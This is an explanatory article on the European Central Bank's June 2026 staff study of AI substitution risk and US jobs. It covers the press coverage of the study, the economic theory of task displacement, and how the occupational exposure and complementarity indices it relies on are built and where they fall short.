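# The European Central Bank's June 2026 study of AI and US jobs

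## What the ECB published and how it was reported

On 22 June 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, published a short study of how artificial intelligence (AI) has affected jobs in the United States. Isabella Moder, a senior economist at the bank, wrote it with Til Pommer. They sorted US occupations into three groups by "AI substitution risk", meaning how likely AI is to replace the people who do the work, and compared the high-risk group with the low-risk group from 2019 to 2025. The high-risk group includes economists and graphic designers, and the low-risk group includes electricians and high school teachers.

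Moder and Pommer (2026), in *AI and the US labour market*, found that high-risk jobs grew about 15 percentage points less than low-risk jobs over the period, and that the gap widened faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They found no statistically significant difference in wage growth between the two groups. They describe the consequences of AI for total employment so far as "inconclusive".

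Within days, newspapers and websites presented these results as proof both that AI is changing American work and that it is not.

### A staff study of another economy

The study is a "box", a short article set apart from the main text of the ECB's *Economic Bulletin*. The bank publishes the Bulletin eight times a year, two weeks after each monetary policy meeting. According to the ECB's *Economic bulletin* page, it presents the information on which the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, bases its decisions. The Bulletin also meets a legal duty to report on the central banks' activities at least quarterly, according to the Banque de France's *ECB Economic Bulletin* page.

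News stories that quote the AI box with the words "the ECB said" make it sound more official than it is. The box was published under the names of two staff economists and makes no policy recommendation. It is one of eight in the ECB's *Economic Bulletin, Issue 4 / 2026* (2026), on subjects as varied as state aid in the European Union and the effect of oil shocks on American financial markets. The policy decision in the same issue did not concern AI. On 11 June the Governing Council raised the bank's three key interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point because the war in the Middle East was pushing up inflation.

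Moder and Pommer studied the United States because they expected the effects of AI to become visible there earlier than in other major economies. Some of the most advanced firms among the early adopters are based there, and the labour market is relatively flexible. Where employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, a change in the kind of worker they want should show up sooner in the number of jobs. For the ECB, the American figures are an early look at effects that may reach the euro area later, though not necessarily on the same scale or at the same speed.

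The study's definition of AI includes chatbots and older applications such as image recognition and automated translation. The study covers what happens when employers adopt AI, but not the jobs that investment in developing and deploying AI may create, which a full account of AI's effect on jobs would include.

### Employment, unemployment and relative change

Employment is a count of people in work, or of jobs. Not everyone without a job counts as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that produces the figures, explains the official rules in its guide *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Each month interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each person aged 16 and over did during a particular week. Anyone who did any work for pay counts as employed, including part-timers. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for work and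 have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed. The labour force is everyone who is employed or unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. The rate therefore leaves out people who have no job and are not looking for one, including many students and retired people and anyone who has given up looking.

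Suppose a town has 96 people in work and 4 looking for it, so its unemployment rate is 4%. Two graphic designers then lose their jobs. If both start applying for new ones, the rate rises to 6%, an increase of two percentage points, or 50% of the original rate. If both retire instead, employment falls just as much, but the labour force shrinks to 98 and the rate stays close to 4%. If both quickly find work in an electrician's business, employment and unemployment return to their original levels, but the town has two fewer designers. Economists call this last case reallocation, meaning a change in which occupations people work in, whether or not total employment changes.

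Unemployment can also rise when nobody is dismissed, because the Bureau counts people looking for their first job as unemployed.

An occupation is the kind of work a person does, while an industry is the kind of thing the employer produces. For example, a hospital accountant's occupation is accounting, and the industry is health care. Moder and Pommer rank occupations, but they also adjust for changes in each industry so that they don't attribute job losses to AI that had other causes, such as factory work moving abroad.

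Their 15-point gap is the difference in growth between two groups of jobs. By itself, it doesn't show how the total number of jobs changed. The invented figures below are for two occupations that start with 1,000 jobs each.

| | High-risk jobs | Low-risk jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total falls | 1,000 to 850 (−15%) | 1,000 to 1,000 (0%) | 2,000 to 1,850 (−7.5%) |
| Total stays the same | 1,000 to 925 (−7.5%) | 1,000 to 1,075 (+7.5%) | 2,000 to 2,000 (0%) |
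| Total rises | 1,000 to 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 to 1,150 (+15%) | 2,000 to 2,150 (+7.5%) |

The gap is 15 points every time. Someone who knew only the gap could not tell which row describes the country.

The actual employment total would not settle the matter either, because it also changes with the population, the business cycle and, in these years, the pandemic. Measuring AI's effect on the total would require knowing how many Americans would have had jobs without AI, and a comparison between two groups of American jobs cannot show this. That is a good reason to use the word "inconclusive".

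### One study, several headlines

Reuters reported the study on the day it came out, in Koranyi's *AI boom's US employment, wage impact muted so far, ECB study finds*. The headline takes the word "muted" from the study's first paragraph, where Moder and Pommer write that the effects on aggregate employment "appear to be muted so far". After presenting their estimates, they switch to "inconclusive", which better describes what they had shown. They did not estimate the effect on total employment, so it could still turn out to be small, large or nil, whereas "muted" implies that it is small.

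Reuters also stretched the word to cover wages. The wage finding is again only a comparison between groups, showing that pay in high-risk jobs did not grow significantly more slowly than pay in low-risk jobs. AI could still have held back or raised pay in both groups.

Koranyi also makes a smaller mistake in writing of jobs moving out of "the most vulnerable sectors" and of junior staff in "highly exposed sectors", because the study is about occupations, not industries. The remark about junior staff comes from other researchers whom Moder and Pommer cite, and their own study has no figures by age. Below its headline, however, the Reuters article quotes Moder and Pommer on the 15-point gap and includes the statement that the labour market was slowly changing shape.

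The other kind of headline also draws on the study's own wording. In the abstract, Moder and Pommer write that AI adoption "is reshaping the US labour market" and "has led to a job reallocation". They repeat the claim about reallocation in the body of the study, although they say in a footnote that their method does not explicitly control for AI adoption. The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, combined the reshaping of jobs with the phrase "mass unemployment" in its headline. The study does not contain that phrase or an estimate of unemployment, only a footnote about other people's work on the subject.

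A day after Reuters' article, the business technology website Tech.co published *AI Boom Hasn’t Altered Labor Force or Wages* (2026). Below the headline, after the word "Report:", Tech.co claims that AI has had "no noticeable impact on jobs or wages" since 2019. Readers can easily mistake this for a second study that contradicts the first, but both articles cover the same ECB study, which Tech.co names as its source and whose figures it repeats. Tech.co also attributes the phrase "no major income effects" to the study, but that is Reuters' wording and does not appear in Moder and Pommer's text, so Tech.co probably relied more on Reuters than on the ECB.

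Tech.co's summary is roughly right about wages, if "no noticeable impact" means "no significant difference between the groups". It is wrong about jobs, because a 15-point gap in employment growth is noticeable. The same article reports that gap a few paragraphs later.

Both versions of the story spread to other countries. In Romania, Income Magazine's *BCE* story credited Reuters and reported a "limited impact" on American wages and jobs. In Slovakia, by contrast, Blaščák (2026) was headlined *AI už mení trh práce. Americké dáta ukazujú, ktoré profesie prehrávajú* ("AI is already changing the labour market. US data show which professions are losing"). The summary under that headline is more careful than most of the English coverage. It says that AI has not caused jobs to disappear across the board so far, but is noticeably shifting their distribution between professions at high and low risk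 of replacement.

Editors could use "reshaping" to describe the change in the mix of jobs and "muted" to describe the change in the total number. Tech.co's mistake was to present the finding about the total as if it covered all of AI's effects on jobs.

### How much unemployment is "mass unemployment"?

The phrase has no agreed numerical definition. The two most recent peaks in the US unemployment rate, in 2009 and 2020, give some idea of the scale.

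The first resulted from the financial crisis. The unemployment rate rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009, four months after the recession officially ended, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The agency's first estimate for that October was 10.2%. FedSmith (2009), a news site for federal employees, reported at the time that 15.7 million people were unemployed, 8.2 million more than at the start of the recession. The rate had last been above 10% in 1982 and 1983.

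The second peak was higher, and unemployment reached it within two months. Falk, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, give a rate of 3.5% for February 2020 and 4.4% for March. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020) put the April rate at 14.7%, after employers shed 20.5 million jobs in a month. Lambert (2020), in *20.5 million lose their jobs in April*, reported that the number of unemployed people rose from 7.1 million to 23.1 million. The revised April rate, 14.8%, is the highest since the monthly series began in 1948. Unemployment was last worse during the Great Depression of the 1930s, when it peaked at nearly 25%, according to AP's *Jobless rate spikes to 14.7 percent, highest since Great Depression* (2020).

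The 14.8% unemployment rate did not count the many Americans who stopped looking for work that spring and so dropped out of the labour force. The Bureau also found that errors in classifying survey answers had probably made unemployment look lower than it was. AP reported that, by some calculations, the true rate was 23.6%.

2009 is probably the more useful comparison for thinking about AI. Most of the people who lost work in April 2020 expected to go back to the same job. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) counts 18.0 million workers on temporary layoff that month and 2.6 million who had lost their jobs permanently. By July 2021, the number on temporary layoff had fallen to 1.2 million and the unemployment rate to 5.4%. A worker whose job AI has taken over can't expect to be recalled in this way. Unemployment rose more slowly before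 October 2009, by five percentage points in 22 months, which is easier to imagine as the result of a technology spreading from firm to firm.

If "mass unemployment" means a return to the 2009 peak, it means one in ten members of the labour force looking for work. Each percentage point of unemployment in 2009 was about 1.5 million people, so AI could have put well over a million Americans out of work without causing what a headline writer would call mass unemployment.

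## Theory: how AI can move jobs without raising unemployment

Moder and Pommer interpret their results with a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 article "The Race between Man and Machine". The framework treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A graphic designer, for instance, meets clients, sketches ideas, retouches photographs and prepares files for the printer. New technology usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest to people.

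The ECB study mentions two effects from Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework: new technology displaces workers, and it supports employment by raising productivity. The framework also includes a third effect, the creation of new tasks for people. Economists' disagreements about AI's long-run consequences are mostly about this third effect.

### From an automated task to total employment

A firm has reason to automate a task when a machine can do it and costs less than the worker. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people but cost so much that paying a cleaner makes more sense. Once a firm switches to the machine, it needs fewer hours of human work to produce the same amount, which is called the displacement effect.

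The firm's costs also fall. If competition forces it to cut its prices, customers may buy more, and the firm needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. Customers who don't buy more have money left over, and when they spend it on other things they create jobs elsewhere. Both responses are part of the productivity effect. This effect is weak when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, because the worker loses the task but prices hardly fall.

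Finally, technology can create new tasks for people. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect and shows that it always raises the demand for labour. Total employment can rise or fall, depending on the balance of all three effects. The paper also estimates from industry data that this balance had become less favourable to workers over the previous three decades, well before ChatGPT. It attributes the slower growth of employment in that period to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

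Over a longer period, the American economy has absorbed very large displacements. Farming employed about 41% of the US workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to White House figures in Quartz (2026). The descendants of farm workers moved into factories, services and professions that had not existed before. At least 18% of American workers today work in roles that did not exist before 1970, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *What makes new work different from more work?* The share is larger when counted from an earlier date. *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil's 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

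### What happens to one occupation

The size of the productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over 30% of an occupation's work at no cost, wages stay the same and are the only expense, and competition makes prices fall in step with costs. Each unit of output then needs 30% less human work, and its price falls by 30%.

Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity that customers buy responds to the price. With a constant e, the quantity becomes 0.7^(−e) times its old level. Multiplying this by the work needed for each unit gives employment as a share of its old level:

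0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The same technology can therefore shrink one occupation and enlarge another. The dividing line is e = 1, where halving the price doubles the quantity. Tawil doubts that e is that high for legal services, since it isn't clear that firms would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whom Tawil quotes, thinks that demand for health care, education and computer code is "almost limitless". For supermarket checkouts, e is probably low, because shoppers have little reason to buy more groceries when one employee overseeing four kiosks replaces four cashiers.

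When e is below 1, the occupation loses jobs but its customers save money. At e = 0.5, the occupation shrinks by 16% and customers spend 16% less on the service, saving an amount equal to the pay of the workers who are no longer needed. If customers spend the savings on other services that also consist entirely of labour, at the same wages, employers there will need that many additional workers, so total employment doesn't change.

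Some of the money may go elsewhere, because AI companies charge for their products, and they and their customers may put the gains into data centres and further automation, as Tawil notes. Wages are also rarely the only expense. If wages are half the cost of a service and other costs stay the same, the 30% saving in labour lowers the price by only 15%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 11%, instead of rising by 20% as in the simpler calculation.

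The example also leaves the other 70% of the job unchanged. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks AI can do, because the remaining tasks may expand or change character. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes one way this could happen. If AI processes a firm's records, dealing with customers becomes a larger part of the job. People who were good mainly at the records move to other occupations, and good negotiators replace them. A count of jobs by occupation would miss this change in workers if the number of jobs stayed the same, as it could.

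### Why unemployment may barely move

Even without AI, people lose and find jobs every month. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. The unemployment rate, u, is steady when the two flows are equal, which means that s(1 − u) = fu. Rearranging gives:

u = s/(s + f)

With illustrative values of 1.5% for s and 30% for f, the unemployment rate is 4.76%. Suppose AI displaces a further 2% of workers over six years, about the size of the shift in job shares that Moder and Pommer found. Spread over 72 months, this adds about 0.03 percentage points to s. The unemployment rate rises to 4.85%, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points.

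The increase is small because few of the displaced workers are unemployed at the same time. In a country with 150 million workers, 2% is three million people, or about 42,000 a month, compared with about 2.25 million others who become unemployed each month for ordinary reasons. When f is 30%, the average search lasts a little over three months, so only about 140,000 of the people displaced by AI are looking for work at any moment.

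The result changes if workers are displaced faster or new jobs are harder to find. All the inputs in this table are illustrative. Each rate is where unemployment would settle if the monthly flows continued.

| | Monthly job loss (s) | Monthly job finding (f) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% |
| AI displaces 2% of workers over six years | 1.53% | 30% | 4.8% |
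| AI displaces 2% in one year | 1.67% | 30% | 5.3% |
| AI displaces 10% in two years | 1.92% | 30% | 6.0% |
| No extra job loss, but job finding falls by a third | 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% |
| AI displaces 10% in two years and job finding halves | 1.92% | 15% | 11.3% |

Unemployment rises more when the job-finding rate falls by a third than when AI displaces a tenth of all workers in two years, even though the first case involves no extra job losses. Employers can lower the job-finding rate by not replacing people who leave. Human resources executives already see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

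The same brief cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 20%. With job loss at 1.5% a month, job finding would have to fall from 30% to 6% to produce that rate, and the average search would last about 17 months. If job finding instead stayed at 30%, job loss would have to rise fivefold.

The formula treats all unemployed people alike, so it probably overstates how easily people in shrinking occupations find new work. Tawil cites research showing that telephone operators in the 1930s, and later factory workers who faced Chinese competition, struggled to find new jobs after losing theirs. In the slow case, where 2% of workers are displaced over six years, unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1 if each displaced worker needed a year to find a job. The rise would be smaller if some of them gave up looking.

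Keeping f at 30% also assumes that employers elsewhere are creating enough vacancies. Whether they would keep doing so with much more capable AI depends partly on how many new tasks emerge for people.

### Will people get the new tasks?

Each earlier machine could do only a narrow range of things, so most new tasks went to people. Workers had to load and repair power looms, for example. AI may be different if it can learn new tasks as soon as they appear. It would then weaken the reinstatement effect as well as strengthen the displacement effect.

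Anton Korinek, an economist who studies very advanced AI, has argued that labour could become "optional for the economy" if developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work people can. Tawil, who quotes him, also cites Susskind's concern that there might not be enough demand to employ everyone who wants a job. Economists have begun to take such arguments more seriously. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago describes recent AI as "potentially an industrial revolution-scale event, if not more" in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

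Acemoglu's reply is that many jobs could survive if AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can't switch between tasks as workers do. In remarks reported in May 2026 by Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, he said that an X-ray technician has 30 different tasks and moves easily between file formats, databases and ways of working. This is a reason to expect slower displacement, but it would no longer apply if agents learned to switch.

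Another reply is that the supply of new tasks depends on what companies choose to build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish five kinds of technological change and conclude that only the kind that creates new tasks is "unambiguously pro-worker". They believe AI could do this by extending people's judgement and helping them acquire skills faster. But they think companies will invest too little in such tools, partly because firms and developers have the wrong incentives and partly because of an ideology that favours automation. They propose remedies including changes to taxes and competition policy. They explain how new tasks could keep appearing, but don't predict that they will. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) also expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but their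 scenarios include the complete obsolescence of human labour.

The history of new occupations supports these replies less than it may seem, because the 18% of Americans in roles that did not exist before 1970 got those roles when machines could not do most of that work.

People might still have work even if AI became better than them at everything. Susskind, despite his concern about demand, gives three reasons. The first is comparative advantage. If Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he would still do better to play football and leave the knitting to others. Similarly, it could be efficient to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people. The second is that customers may prefer a human, as chess fans do although computers play better. The third is that some decisions may seem to require a person's moral judgement. Susskind warns that comparative advantage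 does not show how many jobs would be left to people or whether they would pay enough to live on. Susskind (2026) nevertheless described himself as optimistic about AI and work in a lecture at Gresham College in London.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the extreme case, an economy in which computing power keeps growing and, with enough of it, computers can do all valuable work. Computers eventually perform every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may work alongside them, or keep less essential work such as hospitality and the arts. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, so labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

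However, total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they would collectively earn at least as much. The argument can fail if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy is also bidding for, and it applies only to workers as a group, so some could still lose heavily. It is also of little help in understanding unemployment, because pay in the model adjusts until everyone has work.

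Restrepo, who sits on an Anthropic advisory council, also compares two routes to such an economy. If computing power is scarce, firms automate work gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, firms automate each kind of work as soon as the algorithm for it exists. Employment in that work then drops at once, and some workers' pay can fall suddenly. In a real labour market, where people need time to find new jobs, the gradual route would resemble the six-year case in the table above, and the sudden one could resemble the cases with much higher unemployment.

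## How occupations are scored for the risk of replacement by AI

To see whether AI has begun to displace workers, Moder and Pommer scored occupations using an existing index that one team created and another adjusted. The first team measured each occupation's exposure, meaning how far AI's abilities overlap with the abilities the work requires. The second lowered the scores of occupations in which AI seems more likely to support people than to replace them. Moder and Pommer call the result "AI substitution risk", their own label, adopted for ease of reading.

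The index contains no data on job losses, and its scores aren't probabilities. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of losing a job to AI, though the label makes it sound that way.

### Measuring exposure

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) began with ten applications of AI: abstract strategy games such as chess, video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and the recognition of musical tracks. They took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had been tracking progress in AI. To describe occupations, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates every occupation on 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness.

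They then surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about how closely each application is related to each ability. The answers gave every pair a score between 0 and 1. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten scores and can range from 0 to 10.

An occupation's exposure is an average of A across the 52 abilities, in which the abilities that matter most to the job count most:

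exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation, and I is its importance. Both come from the Labor Department's database, and Felten and colleagues divide each by its highest possible value so that they count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension scores 4.88 out of 7 for prevalence and 4.5 out of 5 for importance, so its weight is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0.

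Suppose a job needed only oral comprehension and static strength, and that A were 6 for the first and 2 for the second (both numbers are invented). With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the job's exposure would be (0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 2)/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 5.4. With the weights swapped, it would be about 2.6.

Dividing by the total weight changes the ranking of some occupations considerably. Without it, surgeons would have the third-highest exposure and physicists the fourth. With it, physicists rank 61st and surgeons 387th, about halfway down the list. Surgeons fall further because they rely on a broad range of abilities, including physical ones that have little to do with AI, while physicists rely heavily on a smaller set of mostly cognitive abilities.

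Finally, Felten and colleagues standardise the scores so that the average occupation has a score of zero. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, while dancers and fitness trainers have the lowest.

These scores measure how related an AI application is to a human ability, not how well AI performs, so nothing in the formula increases when AI improves. Someone who rates translation as closely related to oral comprehension may not know whether machine translation is any good.

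Exposure scores also don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. After ChatGPT came out, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated the index with language modelling as the only application, and telemarketers moved to the top. Their exposure score is the same whether a language model suggests replies during a call or makes the call itself.

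The correlation between the new scores and the original ones was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. The choice of applications therefore matters little, but this is because all ten relate mainly to thinking and perception. As a result, the index largely separates desk jobs from physical ones.

### Adjusting for complementarity

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure to AI, but few people would expect it to affect them in the same way. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) try to capture this difference with a measure of complementarity, θ (theta). An occupation has a high θ when AI is more likely to support its workers than to replace them.

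They built θ from the same Labor Department database, which also describes working conditions. They chose 11 of its 57 "work contexts", added the amount of preparation a job requires, and grouped these into six components.

| Component | What it includes | Why it might protect workers |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions, public speaking | AI can't fully replace a lawyer persuading a jury |
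| Responsibility | For other workers' results, for others' health and safety | Accountable decisions call for human oversight |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors, working close to other people | AI would need advanced and costly machinery |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to make decisions, how often decisions arise | People may want a human in charge when mistakes are serious |
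| Routine | How little of the job is automated, how far workers set their own tasks | Unstructured work is hard to turn into rules |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Each of the six components has a score of up to 100, and θ is the average of these scores divided by 100. It ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

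The adjusted index, which Pizzinelli and colleagues call C-AIOE, is the original exposure score (AIOE) multiplied by a number that falls as θ rises:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Here θmin is the lowest value of θ, 0.31. Hand cutters and trimmers have this value, so their multiplier is 1.00 and they keep their whole exposure score. The multiplier is 0.73 for an occupation with the median θ. The lowest multiplier is 0.53, for oral surgeons, so complementarity removes at most 47% of an occupation's exposure.

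### A programmer and a teacher

Moder and Pommer illustrate the index with a computer programmer and a computer science teacher. They write that the two have the same exposure, but the teacher has a lower risk because AI is more complementary to the teacher's tasks. The scores below are invented to show how this can happen. Exposure is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Programmer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
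| Communication | 45 | 90 |
| Responsibility | 35 | 50 |
| Physical conditions | 20 | 35 |
| Criticality | 60 | 65 |
| Routine | 60 | 80 |
| Skills | 80 | 100 |
| θ (average divided by 100) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Multiplier | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Exposure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AI substitution risk | 0.65 | 0.49 |

In this example, the teacher's risk is about a quarter lower than the programmer's, and the biggest reason is that teachers talk to people more.

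Computer science teachers in higher education may be somewhat more exposed to AI than programmers. In the 2023 version of the exposure scores for language models, the teachers score 1.390 and programmers 1.025.

Two of the study's other examples show how much complementarity can affect an occupation's risk group. High school teachers score 1.249 in the same 2023 list and graphic designers only 0.527, yet Moder and Pommer place teachers in the low-risk group and graphic designers in the high-risk group. Electricians are also in the low-risk group, but they aren't among the 350 occupations most exposed to language models. The low-risk group therefore includes both people whose work AI barely affects and people whose work it could change a great deal, by helping them if the index is right.

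About half of the published exposure scores are negative, because the average is zero. Multiplying a negative score by 0.53 brings it closer to zero, so high complementarity would raise the occupation's risk instead of lowering it. The formula makes sense only if all the scores are first made positive by adding a constant to each one, and the ranking of occupations can depend on the size of that constant.

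An occupation with an exposure of 0.9 and a θ of 0.75 would have an adjusted score of 0.50, while one with an exposure of 0.5 and a θ of 0.40 would have a score of 0.46, so the first is at higher risk. If every exposure score were one point higher, the adjusted scores would be 1.06 and 1.37, and the second occupation would be at higher risk. Moder and Pommer don't say which exposure scale they used.

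### How much depends on judgement

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the work contexts by their own judgement. They also gave the six components equal weight, which they describe as a cautious choice while little is known about how employers will adopt AI. They then ran several checks.

A principal component analysis tested whether a few combined factors could replace all six components. The best two factors account for only about 65% of the variation, so the components measure different things.

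Leaving out one component at a time had larger effects. With all six components, the correlation between θ and exposure is weak and positive, at 0.17. It rises to 0.41 without physical conditions and falls to −0.21 without skills. Whether highly exposed occupations also tend to be complementary to AI therefore depends on whether long training counts as protection. Pizzinelli and colleagues give a reason to think it does, but no evidence from workers who have had to adapt.

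The ECB study lists economists as a high-risk occupation. According to Pizzinelli and colleagues, economists would look more complementary to AI if the responsibility component were left out. That component covers responsibility for other workers' results and for people's health and safety. Most economists have little responsibility of either kind, but it isn't obvious that this makes them easier to replace.

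Pizzinelli and colleagues also tried a formula in which the multiplier falls exponentially as θ rises, and their main results, which concern differences between six countries, held. Moder and Pommer use the index to sort American occupations into three groups. With the other formula, an occupation near a boundary could change groups even if the international pattern stayed the same.

### A ranking, not a count

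Both parts of the index score occupations relative to one another, so sorting occupations into three groups would produce a high-risk group and a low-risk group whether AI could replace every worker or none.

For this reason, Pizzinelli and colleagues warn against using exposure to estimate the absolute number of workers affected. They report that 29.7% of American workers are in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, where "high" and "low" mean above and below the median occupation. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI threatens three in ten jobs.

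An occupation with a low score can still lose jobs. For example, AI that makes lawyers more productive can reduce their number if demand for legal advice doesn't grow enough. Pizzinelli and colleagues add that people in complementary occupations could lose out if they lack the skills to work with AI. The index also leaves out new tasks that AI creates.

### Overlap with earlier automation

Before the adjustment, the most exposed jobs are mostly "cognitive", meaning non-routine work such as management and the professions. Afterwards, many more are routine jobs, which computers and other machines were taking over long before ChatGPT. Pizzinelli and colleagues give the following breakdown of workers.

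| Occupations | Cognitive | Routine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by exposure | 61% | 37% | 3% |
| Top half after the adjustment | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Top tenth by exposure | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Top tenth after the adjustment | 30% | 69% | 0% |

After the adjustment, 49% of workers in the top quarter are in routine jobs, almost the same share as in the top half. The ECB study's high-risk group probably has a similar make-up.

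Part of this overlap is deliberate. The routine component lowers θ for jobs that are already highly automated, because Pizzinelli and colleagues expect technology to keep replacing workers in them. They may well be right, but including this component makes the index less useful for isolating the effect of AI. If ordinary office software was already eliminating clerical jobs, the high-risk group would keep losing those jobs with or without AI.

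Felten and colleagues wanted to separate AI from robotics, and they gave physical jobs their lowest scores. After the adjustment, manual work accounts for nearly a fifth of employment in the top half. Moder and Pommer give order picking, which is collecting goods for dispatch, as an example of high-risk work in manufacturing. Robots could reduce the number of order pickers even without chatbots.

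### An index from before AI agents

Felten and colleagues used occupational data from May 2020 and a list of AI applications from a project that had been less active since 2017. They limited the index to "narrow" AI, which finds patterns in data and makes predictions. They also assumed that each application affects an ability independently of the others. But an AI agent may read a customer's message, look up the account and write a reply, and it is useful because it combines these steps.

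Complementarity scores may become outdated even faster than exposure scores. Complementarity depends partly on what people are willing to leave to a machine, and Pizzinelli and colleagues expect that to change as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. They give medical diagnosis and driving as examples of tasks that societies may at first refuse to hand over completely, but later agree to.

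To represent such a change, they add a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − w × (θ − θmin))

The standard index has w = 1. If w falls to 0.5, the risk scores in the example above rise from 0.65 to 0.72 for the programmer and from 0.49 to 0.64 for the teacher, which halves the gap between them. At w = 0 the gap disappears. Scores would rise by the largest percentage for the occupations that now look safest. An index with a fixed θ can't show such a change between 2019 and 2025, even though ChatGPT was released in that period.

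### Scores from actual use

Another approach is to look at what people do with AI. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work. Fifteen start from AI's capabilities and four from records of its use. One method is to match conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to the tasks that make up each occupation, then calculate the share of those tasks that appears in the conversations. Some of these studies also separate conversations in which AI does the task from those in which it assists.

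*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic, combines the two approaches. Its "observed exposure" measure accounts for both what language models could do in theory and how people use them, and gives more weight to automated uses.

Unlike the ECB study's index, usage data can keep up with new models, but the users of one company's chatbot are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found that reweighting the data to match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment shares shrank estimates based on observed users by 42% to 93%. They also concluded that the bias in such data reflects help for existing users more directly than the replacement of workers. That is a serious drawback for a study of job losses, because people who have lost their jobs no longer use a chatbot for that work.

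The two kinds of measure give different results for clerical work, which matters a great deal for the ECB study. Clerical occupations have the highest scores on the IMF's adjusted index. According to a research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, several of them rank high on exposure but low on current use. If their employment falls, employers may have automated the work with systems that don't show up in chatbot records, or AI may have had little to do with it. The risk score can't distinguish between these explanations.

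Brookings warns that results can depend on the measure chosen. However, EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) repeated its labour-market analysis with five measures of exposure, including the original index by Felten and colleagues, and reached similar findings each time. That is some reassurance about exposure, but the ECB study's risk groups also depend on complementarity, which is why high school teachers are in the low-risk group.

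## The ECB's comparison of occupations from 2019 to 2025

Moder and Pommer sorted occupations into three risk groups and compared employment in 2019 and 2025. High-risk jobs fell by more than 4% on average, while low-risk jobs rose by 13%. The high-risk share of US employment went from 35% to 33%, and the low-risk share from 23% to 25%.

That leaves about 42% of jobs in the medium-risk group in both years. If that share did not change at all, the published figures imply roughly these changes for every 100 jobs that existed in 2019.

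| | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
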